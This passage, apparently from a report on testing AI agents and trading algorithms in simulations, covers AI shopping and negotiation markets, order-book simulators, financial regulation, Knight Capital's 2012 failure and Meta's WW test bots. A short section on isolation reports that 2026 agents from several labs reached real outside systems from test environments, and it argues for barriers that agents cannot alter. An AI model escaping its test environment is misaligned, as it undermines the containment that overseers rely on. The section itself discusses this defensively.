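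Dropping the less promising designs early is usually a better way to save money than cutting the number of repeats. Using three repeats instead of 30 leaves the model unchanged and reduces the cost of the first set-up to $90,000. But a failure that occurs in one run out of ten then has a 73 per cent chance of never appearing for a given design, compared with 4 per cent for 30 repeats.

### Magentic Marketplace

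*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, is a complete market of this kind with published code. Assistant agents buy for customers, and service agents sell for businesses. All of them connect to a central server that has only three endpoints, which are addresses where agents can send requests. One registers the agent, one lists the available actions, and one carries out an action. If the builder later adds refunds or reviews, these appear in the list of actions and the existing agents keep working.

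An agent can take five actions: search for businesses, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment or fetch its new messages. Only assistants can search and pay, and only service agents can make proposals. Agents with fixed rules can use the same server alongside language-model agents.

The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, in two separate settings, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The program creates businesses that sell what the customer wants, draws their prices at random and gives only some of them the right features. The assistant isn't given the prices or features at first and has to ask for them.

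The researchers score each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $20 on average, the value is $40, so a suitable restaurant that charges $18 yields a utility of $22. A restaurant that charges $15 but has no outdoor seating yields −$15, because the customer has paid and the fit is zero. This rule gives no credit for a partly suitable meal, but it makes errors easy to count. Consumer welfare is the sum of the utilities.

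A welfare figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Bansal and colleagues calculated four baselines, all restricted to businesses that sell the right items. The first is a random choice among these businesses, the second is the cheapest regardless of its features, and the third is a random choice among those with the right features. The fourth is the cheapest business that meets every requirement, which gives the best possible result. They ran each experiment five times. When agents had to write their own searches, the leading commercial models beat the first two baselines. When agents were given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum. This gap suggests that agents had more trouble finding the right business than bargaining with it.

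In the restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut welfare by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, by 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations fill the prompt with irrelevant material and bring in poor offers early.

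The agents chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though their most balanced case falls below that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. This preference hurts customers when a better offer arrives a few seconds later, though not when the offers are equally good. It also gives businesses a reason to spend on speed instead of quality. A market operator could use the same simulation to test a remedy, such as holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together.

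Interpreting the scores also required reading the logs. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored badly, and a manual check of seven trials found that it sometimes stopped before paying, bought far too much, or criticised its own mistakes while making them. Its welfare was low because it could not operate the market, so we can infer little from it about how a competent but weak bargainer would do.

Newer models have replaced all of those in the experiment, so its percentages should not be applied to agents a company would deploy now. Testers can use the published code to repeat the measurements with current models. In the simulated market, customers also never come back and agents don't learn from earlier purchases, so a seller who cheats loses no future business. This could make manipulation look more profitable than it would be in a real market.

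### Re-running a market with real owners

Another drawback of invented customers is that nobody can ask them whether they are happy with what they got. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) instead used 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, which traded for them on the messaging service Slack without consulting anyone. A program randomly chose which agent moved next. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

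Anthropic ran a market four times in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing the runs shows the model's effect, because nearly everything else stayed the same. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 in one run and for $38 in another, where Haiku was selling it.

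The employees did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals made by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. A tester who relied on complaints or satisfaction surveys would have missed the disadvantage. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

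The earlier experiment had only four runs, and its market was unusually friendly because the traders were colleagues with a gift of $100. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee's agent chatted with them briefly about their taste, then went to a trading floor to find them a better book. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. Again, the choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

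The participants also ranked ten books themselves, which showed how well the agents knew their owners' preferences. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but random guessing would give 50 per cent. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

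Magentic Marketplace could not have shown this weakness, because each assistant there starts with an accurate description of what its customer needs. A builder can fix this, even with invented customers, by writing a full set of preferences for scoring but giving the agent only what a person might mention in a five-minute conversation.

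## Testing trading algorithms in simulated financial markets

Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal had to invent the rules of their markets. But a stock exchange publishes its rules, down to the format of each message, so a programmer can copy the exchange quite faithfully. The other traders are much harder to copy, and a test of a trading algorithm depends mostly on how they react to the algorithm.

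### The order book

For each stock, an exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of the offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. Each limit order gives a price and a number of shares. A very small book might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 600 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 400 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 2,000 |

A trader who wants to sell 2,000 shares immediately sends a market order, which accepts the best prices available. The exchange matches it with the highest-priced buy orders first, and with the oldest first among orders at the same price. In this example, 500 shares sell for $10.00 each, 500 for $9.99 and 1,000 for $9.98. The trader receives $19,975, which is $25 less than if every share had sold for $10.00, and the best remaining buy price has fallen from $10.00 to $9.98. This effect of an order on the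 price is called market impact.

### Why replaying a past day misleads

Backtesting, the traditional way to test a trading algorithm, runs it against a recording of a past day. Suppose the algorithm sells 2,000 shares, waits a minute and sells 2,000 more, and the recorded order book looks the same both times. Each sale costs $25, for a total of $50.

But on the recorded day, nobody made the first sale. In a real market, other traders would see it, and some buyers would suspect more was coming and cancel their orders. If the best remaining buyers offer $9.90, the second sale brings in only $19,800, which adds a cost of $200. The two sales together then cost $225, or 4.5 times the replayed cost.

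Such withdrawals can trigger more withdrawals. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell. Each cancels its offers when volatility exceeds its own threshold. As the price falls and volatility rises, they leave one after another. Fewer offers remain, so the next sale moves the price further.

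Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025) say in *LOB-Bench* that backtesting assumes the algorithm has no market impact, which is reasonable for small orders placed far enough apart. A more careful replay removes the shares that the algorithm has bought or sold from the recorded book. Even then, as *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) points out, the recorded traders still send their original orders. This makes replay almost entirely unsuitable for finding systemic failures, because they consist of traders reacting to one another.

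### How an interactive simulator works

An interactive simulator replaces the recording with programs that trade. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) built ABIDES, a well-known open-source example, to run tens of thousands of trading agents.

In ABIDES the exchange is also an agent. It receives orders, matches them by price and age, and sends confirmations, using messages modelled on Nasdaq's. Every message passes through a central program, the kernel, which keeps time to the nanosecond and delays the message by the time the sender spent computing plus the time the message takes to travel. Suppose two traders react to a price change. The first is 10 microseconds from the exchange and needs 5 to decide, so its order arrives 25 microseconds after the change, because the price update and the order each take 10 microseconds to travel. The second is 4 milliseconds away and runs a better model that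 needs 2 milliseconds. Its order arrives after 10 milliseconds, 400 times as late, and may miss the price the trader was responding to.

Background traders are agents that stand in for the rest of the market. Each wakes at intervals, cancels its unfilled orders and requests the latest price from the exchange. It also receives an imprecise reading of the stock's real price at that moment on the historical day, and combines this with its previous estimate of the fundamental price, which is what the stock is worth regardless of the last trade. The trader buys if the simulated price is below its updated estimate and sells if it is above. The algorithm under test trades in the same market, so the background traders react to any price change it causes.

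To isolate the algorithm's effect, the tester simulates the same day twice, once with the algorithm and once without. ABIDES gives every agent its own sequence of random numbers. If all agents shared one sequence, the algorithm would use up some of the numbers and change the other agents' random choices, which the tester could mistake for reactions to the algorithm's trades.

Byrd and colleagues simulated the market of 30 September 2008 with 100 background traders and one buyer, who placed a single large order at 10 a.m. The price jumped and stayed higher for a considerable time. Oddly, the buyer profited from the rise it had caused, making an average of $2,633 on a moderate order and $12,502 on a very large one. This should worry testers, because a learning algorithm could discover the same strategy in the simulator and then try it with real money.

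The historical price also pulls the simulated price back toward it. However far the simulated price falls, the background traders keep receiving readings based on historical prices that don't include the fall, so they buy. Real investors have no such information, and many take a sharp fall as a sign that something is wrong. ABIDES with these traders is therefore better for estimating the cost of a large order than for showing whether the order could start a crash.

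### Faster simulators and generated orders

ABIDES processes one event at a time, but training agents in simulated markets takes a very large number of runs. Later tools made this training easier. *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) connected ABIDES to Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. *JAX-LOB* (Frey, Sapora and colleagues, 2023) moved the order book to graphics processors, which can run thousands of books in parallel. A faster order book does not make the other traders react, however. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trains several agents with JAX-LOB but still merges their orders into a fixed recording, so the agents can affect one another but no other traders respond to them.

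Another approach is to train a neural network on recorded orders, much as a language model is trained on text, and have it generate each new order from the previous ones. The previous orders include those of the algorithm under test, so the generated market can react to it even though nobody wrote rules for the simulated traders. MarS, presented in 2025, is one such simulator. *TradeFM* (2026) was trained on billions of transactions in US shares.

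LOB-Bench, the benchmark by Nagy and colleagues, measures how closely generated orders resemble real ones by comparing histograms of quantities such as the gap between the best buy and sell prices. One of its scores is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two histograms, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. If the gap is one cent 60 per cent of the time in real data and 50 per cent in generated data, and two cents otherwise, the score is 0.1. Nagy and colleagues found that scores got worse the longer a model ran, because each generated order becomes part of the input for the next and small errors accumulate. This is a serious weakness for crash simulations, which may need long runs.

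Resembling real data is also different from reacting realistically. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested the reaction by feeding large orders, each split into 100 small ones, into five generative models on five Nasdaq stocks. In real markets, the impact of a large order roughly follows a square-root law:

I = Y × σ × (Q / V)^0.5

Here I is the change in price, σ the daily volatility, Q the size of the order, V the day's trading volume and Y a constant of about 0.5. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. After the order ends, about a third of the impact disappears fairly quickly and about half in the longer run.

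All five models reacted to the large order on every stock. A large order moves the price partly by using up orders in the book, so the researchers repeated each test with the order hidden from the model. The impact was then at most a third as large, which suggests that most of it came from the models' reaction. But the impact grew too quickly with order size. The exponent ranged from 0.63 to 1.21 instead of 0.5, and at 1.21 an order four times as large moves the price more than five times as far. For AMD shares, Y was 4 to 17 times the real value. The price also showed no credible recovery afterwards. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that these models are not yet suitable for training algorithms that execute large orders.

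MarS is not among the five models tested, and its developers reported that impact did grow with the square root of order size. Nigmatulin and colleagues object that the MarS experiment did not separate other traders' reactions from the order's mechanical effect on the order book. As of late 2026, a replay leaves out most of the impact of a large order, while the generative models in this test exaggerate it. A tester could use the two as rough lower and upper estimates, although the true impact may fall outside that range.

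### The statistics a simulated market should reproduce

Researchers usually judge a simulated market by whether it reproduces regularities found in nearly all real ones. One is heavy tails, meaning that extreme returns (percentage changes in price) are far more common than a normal distribution would predict. Another is clustered volatility, in which large moves tend to follow large moves, whether up or down. Returns also have little autocorrelation, so today's return is almost no help in predicting whether tomorrow's will be positive or negative. The last is market impact (the effect of trades on prices) of a realistic size and shape.

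A simulator without these regularities is of little use. If daily returns followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2 per cent, which is typical of US shares, the market would fall by 6 per cent or more in a day about once in 14,000 years, but the US market fell that far on three days in March 2020. And if returns in the simulator were predictable, an algorithm could look profitable by exploiting a pattern that real markets don't have.

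But a simulator can reproduce the regularities of real markets and still reveal little about crashes. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage part of people's savings. The table compares the simulation with the shares of 20 large US companies.

| Statistic | Real shares, 1990–2022 | Simulation without agents | Agents manage 15% of the market |
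|---|---|---|---|
| Annual volatility | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.7% |
| Excess kurtosis (heavy tails; 0 if normal) | 9.4 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Correlation of the size of one day's move with the next | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of one day's return with the next | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

The simulation without agents was almost certain to match the real data, because it joins together stretches of real returns averaging 20 days. It passes the test, as an exact replay of the data would, although it contains no mechanism that could cause a crash. Adding the agents also barely changes the statistics, even though in this model they push the market down by more than 2 per cent in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. These statistics would therefore not distinguish a market with that danger from one without it.

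The data used to validate market simulators come mostly from ordinary days. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) describes a model market with three states (collapsed, continuous and frozen) and finds that the market's response to the same trading strategy can differ sharply between them. Matching years of continuous trading therefore doesn't show that a simulator is accurate in a collapse.

### What the law requires

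The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, in an environment separate from the one it uses for live trading. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it continues to work in a stressed market. The regulation does not specify how realistic the simulated market has to be.

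The firm must also run conformance tests to check that the algorithm interacts correctly with the exchange's matching system and processes its data properly. These tests cover the part of a market that simulators already copy well. Before deployment, it must set limits on the algorithm's orders, its positions, and the number of securities and trading venues it uses.

Once a year, the firm must stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months, and with twice its highest trading volume. This is a reasonable check of one firm's capacity, but it doesn't test the whole market. The 34 agents in the polling example could each pass it and still overload the server together.

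A companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges and other trading venues to provide facilities where members can test how their algorithms react to disorderly conditions, for example by trading made-up securities. Members may test elsewhere if they declare that they have tested and how. The venue does not have to check whether the test was adequate. Only the venue could run many members' algorithms together, but the regulation's provisions on testing facilities don't require it to.

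The rules predate language-model agents. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that covers testing and the use of AI (ESMA, 2026). The law firm Macfarlanes notes that Regulation 2017/589 does not explicitly mention AI, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure shows why it matters exactly what a firm tests. On 1 August, the US broker received 212 small orders from customers. Its order router, the program that passes orders on to exchanges, responded by sending millions of orders in 45 minutes. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

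Knight had written new code for a trading programme that started that day. A technician installed it on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on, so flagged orders switched it on again when they reached the eighth server.

Power Peg had a second fault. It split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

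Testing the new code in even a perfect simulated market would probably have found nothing, because the seven servers that had it worked correctly. A simple test of Power Peg in 2005 would have exposed the missing counter without realistic traders. The missed server is harder to catch before release, since a test environment has its own servers and engineers may well install the code correctly on all of them. The SEC says a second person checking the installation could have found the mistake. Knight introduced the code gradually over several days, but the flagged orders that triggered the fault only arrived when the programme began.

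A simulation could still have helped if testers had made the router repeat an order endlessly, without first working out what might cause this, and checked whether anything stopped it. At Knight, nothing would have stopped it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and no check compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The simulation could also have included the response of Knight's staff, who removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

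The damage extended beyond Knight. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### From one algorithm to a whole market

Unlike Knight's broken router, every agent in Kohli's simulation of automated wealth management works as intended, yet together the agents can still push the market down.

Each client has an agent that buys and sells shares in 20 companies according to fixed rules. The agent uses one of a few underlying AI models to judge which shares will do well. Half of the agents also have a volatility target. If the target is 12 per cent and measured volatility rises to 24 per cent, the agent halves the client's shareholdings. Three in ten agents have a drawdown control, which halves the holdings once the client has lost 15 per cent. Both rules are sensible for an individual client. But all the agents measure volatility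 the same way, so many sell at once. Their sales lower prices and raise volatility, which can trigger more sales.

Kohli took as many inputs as possible from data. The underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real trading. The market shares of the AI models come from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent. The correlation between different models' views, 0.48, comes from the trading experiments of Ross and colleagues. Kohli also adjusted the agents' activity so that they replace their portfolios about once a year, somewhat more often than ordinary households do. Kohli had to assume the share of the market that agents manage, and varied it from 1 to 15 per cent.

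The main measure of loss is the agent-caused fall that is exceeded in only 1 per cent of five-day periods. It was 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent at 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent at 15 per cent. The loss grows more slowly than adoption because of the square-root law. The always-active agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that had the same views and rules but reviewed each client only about once a month.

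The effect of concentration is more surprising. When there are very many agents, the effective number of independent opinions among them is

N = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here h is the part of an agent's view that is specific to its client, ρ is the correlation between models, and H measures how concentrated the agents are among providers, with 1 meaning they all use the same one. With h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, N is about 2, so millions of agents hold roughly two independent opinions. Yet spreading them evenly over ten providers did not measurably reduce the market-wide falls. An agent that changes its opinion usually sells one share to buy another, which can distort the prices of both but keeps the money in the market, whereas the volatility and drawdown rules take money out.

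A provider's error does more damage when more agents rely on that provider. When Kohli gave the agents of the dominant provider falsely pessimistic views for five days, the market fell by 1.05 per cent. When one of ten equal providers made the same error, the market fell by 0.19 per cent. In Kohli's model, using more providers protects against one provider's mistake but does little against simultaneous selling, which qualifies the warnings by Ross and colleagues and by Nagaraj and Lee about shared models. Kohli reduced the main loss measure by 63 per cent by giving agents different thresholds, spreading their trades over five days and capping their total trading under stress.

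The simulation also corrected a simplified calculation, which had suggested that slower trading would help most against volatility targets. In the full model, different thresholds worked much better against them, with a 65 per cent reduction compared with 19 per cent for slower trading. Slower trading worked better against drawdown controls.

Finally, Kohli added the agents to seven historical crises. In 2020 the 20 shares fell by 39.7 per cent from peak to trough, and agents managing 10 per cent of the market would have deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In 1998 they would have added 2.5 points. In 2008, when prices fell much more slowly, they would have made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and started buying back before the market reached its lowest point.

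These figures look more precise than they are. The agents' trades move prices, but everyone else's behaviour still comes from the recording. In a real market, some investors would buy what the agents were selling too cheaply, which would reduce the fall, and others would sell first because they expected the agents to follow. Kohli acknowledges this, and also that the model covers only large US companies and uses agents that follow rules instead of running on language models. There is no data yet on how language-model agents trade at scale. The finding that simultaneous automatic selling matters more than the number of providers is more useful, since the mitigation lowered losses under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. However, all 14 kept the same basic assumptions about how the other investors behave.

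## Running test bots on a live platform's own software

A programmer can't copy Facebook as faithfully as a stock exchange, because Facebook's behaviour depends on hundreds of millions of lines of code, including mistakes that its engineers haven't found and so couldn't put into a model. In *WES*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) proposed simulating only the users, with bots that use the platform's own software in place of people. They call this web-enabled simulation, and Facebook's version is called WW.

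### What the real software adds

WW's bots send messages and friend requests through the same code on the company's servers as real users do, so the platform's actual rules, ranking and bugs affect them. Ahlgren and colleagues call this platform realism. They distinguish it from end-user realism, which is how closely the bots behave like people. Some tests need little end-user realism. For Facebook's Messenger app, a community of bots that regularly messaged each other was enough to detect some faults, because those faults reduced the number of messages sent.

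Such a drop can occur even when every conventional test passes, because those tests usually follow one user at a time. Ahlgren and colleagues use the term "social bugs" for faults that arise between users. They estimate that up to 25 per cent of Facebook's most serious bugs were social bugs, and that a program could automatically recognise at least a tenth of these. On those figures, only about 2.5 per cent of the serious bugs were clearly detectable by an automatic test.

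Running bots on the real software also has drawbacks. A separate model can simulate a month in minutes, but WW can run only as fast as the platform does, and speeding up the bots may cause faults that would not occur at normal speed. The platform also keeps changing; Facebook's engineers were making more than 100,000 changes to the code each week. In 2020 the bots called the back-end code directly, without using the app's screens, so they could not have found faults in the screens themselves, such as a broken button.

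### One scenario in WW

Suppose engineers want to make the platform harder for scammers to use. The numbers and rules in this example are invented, because Facebook keeps the details of its work on scams secret.

The engineers first create test accounts for the bots, with an artificial network of friendships that resembles the real one. They then use privacy settings to keep bots and real users apart. The monitoring software can identify bot accounts and exclude them from the company's statistics.

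Each bot reaches the platform through a layer of software called the mechanism, which determines what the bot can see and do. It might let a scammer bot search for accounts and send up to 50 messages a day.

A script sets up the scenario. The scammer bot uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for finding suitable targets, while the target bots follow fixed rules. The bots then act in turn until the run reaches a preset goal, such as a number of steps.

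The engineers can now test a new rule, such as letting accounts less than a week old message only friends of friends. They don't have to change the platform's code, because the mechanism can block all other messages from new accounts. They run the scenario many times with and without the rule and compare how many targets the scammer reaches on average. They also count the harmless messages that the rule blocks, because a ban on all messages would stop every scammer but block every harmless message too.

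A program can search through many such rules automatically. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that a good rule might hide likely victims from scammers without detecting the scammers at all. But real scammers adapt, so testers should retrain the scammer bot under each promising rule. Otherwise, the rule will probably look better than it is.

Engineers can use the same set-up to find software faults by keeping the rules the same and changing the code. A bot trained to look at another bot's private photos should always fail. If it succeeds after an update, the update has probably broken a privacy rule. This test works even if the bot doesn't behave like a person. Comparing scam rules depends much more on how closely the bots resemble real scammers and victims, which is one reason to follow the comparison with a limited release to real users.

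### Testing a simulation with no known right answer

The photo test has a clear right answer, but nobody knows in advance how many targets a scammer should reach. Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues note in *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) that anyone who could predict the result accurately would not need a simulation.

Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two runs. The tester runs the software on an input x to get the result f(x), changes x to x′ in a way that should have a known effect on the result, and compares f(x′) with f(x).

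In the scam example, the tester could renumber all the accounts and keep the friendships, the bots' behaviour and the random draws the same. An account number is only a label, so the scammer should reach exactly as many targets as before:

f(x′) = f(x)

If the scammer reaches 140 targets in the first run and 96 in the second, the simulation has a fault, even though nobody knows whether either number is right. The program may handle accounts in numerical order, like the server in the polling example that always answered the same agents first.

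A relation can also be an inequality, such as that lowering the daily message limit should not let a scammer reach more people. Suppose the tester lowers the limit from 50 messages to 25, and the platform also suspends, at the end of each day, any account that sent more than 30 messages that day. Under the old limit, a scammer that sends as many messages as it can, each to a new person, reaches 50 people on the first day and then loses its account. Under the new limit it is never suspended, and it reaches 250 people in ten days. The relation fails even though all the code works as intended, which shows the tester that two sensible rules work badly together.

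*Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called MIA that tests WW in this way. MIA had more than 40 metamorphic tests and automatically commented on relevant code changes that engineers submitted for review. A sizeable subset of the tests gave results within 20 minutes, fast enough for engineers to use them routinely.

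About half of the tests were flaky when they ran online, meaning they could pass one time and fail the next on the same code. An offline mode reduced this to zero. Repeatability matters because comparing f(x′) with f(x) is useless if f(x) changes from run to run. But running offline probably makes the simulation less realistic. In a post about WW, Facebook (2020) describes the mix of online and offline simulation as a trade-off between speed, scale and realism.

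Someone still has to think of the relations, and *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) uses language-model agents to propose and refine them. As the message limit shows, a relation can sound obvious and still be false, so a person should check the proposals. Metamorphic tests also check only whether a simulation is consistent, so one with unrealistically clumsy scammers could pass them all.

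### A digital twin made of software

In 2021 the Facebook group began to describe WW as a cyber-cyber digital twin, a digital twin of a software system. Ahlgren, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Facebook's Cyber-Cyber and Cyber-Physical Digital Twins*, argue that such twins have unusual advantages over twins of physical systems. *EvoCLINICAL* (2023), which describes a cyber-cyber twin built for an automated cancer registry, lists three. First, engineers can in principle make any change to software, whereas a change suggested by an aircraft engine's twin may be impossible to build. Second, the platform and its twin can each affect the other. Third, a twin can have its own twin, so engineers can test changes to the simulator in a simulation of it.

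The second of these advantages is hard to reconcile with isolation. In 2020, WW recommended changes to Facebook, and developers decided whether to make them. In *Measurement Challenges for Cyber Cyber Digital Twins*, Bojarczuk, Dvortsova and colleagues (2021) expect more of these decisions to become automatic, and warn that this makes accurate measurement more important. A twin of this kind easily keeps up with changes to the platform's code because it runs on that code, but somebody has to retrain its bots when people's behaviour changes.

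### Later use at Meta

In July 2020 Facebook described bots that tried to buy guns or drugs on the simulated platform, but said the project was still only research. By 2022 the company, now called Meta, was using WW in its regular testing. *Testing of and with Cyber-cyber Digital Twins* (Harman and Bojarczuk, 2022) described WW as a twin of both Facebook and Instagram.

That summer, Tuli and colleagues used WW to test how the platform handles reports of harmful content. In one test, a bot posts a live video, a second bot reports it as an unauthorised sale, and a third plays the human reviewer and decides to delete it. The test passes if the platform then deletes the video. A tool called ALPACAS wrote such tests automatically, taking the expected outcome from records of real cases.

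ALPACAS began with 2,464 candidate tests, which passed 31 per cent of the time on average, and kept 39 that passed almost every time, so an engineer can take a failure of one of these seriously. But the method assumes that the human reviewers in the records were right, and it discards tests of the parts of the system that behave erratically, which may well be where unexpected interactions occur.

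*Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the most recent detailed account of WW. Since November 2022, Meta has run a Test Universe, a simulated version of its platforms with about 82,000 test users who post, comment and send messages every day. By August 2023, more than 21,000 employees had taken over a test user to test features by hand.

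Alshahwan and colleagues also compared test users who had built up a history of friends and posts with test users whose accounts were empty. Over ten versions of five apps, an automatic testing tool found 560 crashes with the established users and 260 with the empty accounts, a difference of 115 per cent. Facebook for Android accounted for 266 of the 300 additional crashes. In the other four apps, the total rose from 140 to 174, or by 24 per cent. Testing with new accounts will therefore miss some faults, but how many depends heavily on the app. The experiment counted ordinary crashes, so it is only weak evidence that WW can find failures of a whole community.

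### Have language models replaced scripted bots?

There is no public evidence that Meta uses language models to run its test users. In 2024, each test user had a persona, a group of settings that specified how often the user posted, commented or used other features. If Meta still doesn't use language models, cost alone is probably not the reason. If 82,000 users each made 20 decisions a day at 3,000 tokens per decision, they would cost about $2,500 a day at an illustrative price of $0.50 per million tokens.

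Other companies have used language-model bots more narrowly. In *Breaking Single-Tester Limits* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the bots tested features that need several people, such as group calls. One agent divides the task among the users, an agent on each phone operates the app, and another watches for mistakes. The phone agents can take only five actions, such as tapping a button or handing over to another user. The system completed 82.9 per cent of 41 tasks and helped find 11 bugs. A similar system, described in *Agent for User* (Feng, 2025), became part of TikTok's testing platform and helped find 26 bugs, though it covered only 75 per cent of 24 tasks. When such a bot fails, an engineer first has to find out whether the bot or the app was at fault. A scripted bot repeats its steps exactly, so it is better for checking that an update has not broken anything.

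Language-model bots are more useful for predicting how people will react. Shopify's *SimGym* (2026) sends simulated shoppers, modelled on a shop's real customers, to two versions of the shop's website to predict which will do better. A second paper, also called *SimGym* (2026), found that the predictions for changes to a shop's design correlated strongly with how real customers behaved. But these tests don't cover how shoppers affect one another.

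Language models may be too agreeable to simulate a whole community well. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that language-model agents in simulated social media discussions often drift towards consensus, while real platforms are known for conflict. A simulation with such agents could make a platform look calmer than it is. Most of these academic simulations also run on imitation platforms, which are less realistic than the platform WW uses.

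### Keeping the bots away from real users

The main danger of web-enabled simulation is leakage, when the test affects something outside it. A bot might message a real person, distort the company's statistics or slow the platform for everyone by using too much computing power. Engineers can prevent this by running the test on a separate copy of the platform, or by restricting what the bots can do on the shared one. A copy is safer, but testing on it can miss faults like the one on Knight Capital's eighth server.

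In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached real outside systems from test environments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four such incidents with Anthropic's own models. Anthropic believes they would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The barrier therefore has to be in software that the agent cannot change, and an agent's belief that it is in a simulation cannot replace that barrier.

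Read-only access is the most cautious way to let bots use real data. A read-only bot can't message real users, but reading can still have side effects, such as marking a message as read. Ahlgren and colleagues therefore treat fetching a message as an action, which a read-only bot may not perform, and looking at its text as an observation. Read-only bots can still copy private information into a log, and a language-model bot may also send it to the company that runs the model. Synthetic accounts with invented content avoid this privacy problem and let bots post and send messages, as long as every account the bots can reach is also synthetic.

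For bots that can act, an allow-list names the permitted actions and blocks everything else. A shopping bot might be allowed to put goods in a basket but not to pay for them. An allow-list is safer than a list of forbidden actions, because a language-model agent may try an action that nobody thought to forbid. The list should also cover indirect effects, such as an email that the platform sends automatically when a user receives a friend request.

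Rate limits protect the platform's capacity, but they have to apply to all the bots together, because 10,000 bots that each send one request a second send 10,000 requests a second in total. A shared limit can also prevent the failure the tester is looking for. If the bots in the polling example share a limit of 200 requests a second, they will never overload a server that can answer 1,000, so a test of overload needs a separate copy of the server.

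Finally, a stop switch should cut off every bot at once, and it should trigger automatically when a bot contacts an account outside the test or exceeds a limit. Knight Capital's limit was useless because nothing enforced it. Engineers can test the switch by creating a dummy account that is off limits to the bots and having one of them contact it. They should also check that the switch cancels queued messages, which the platform may otherwise deliver after the bots have stopped.

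## Simulating agents that belong to many companies

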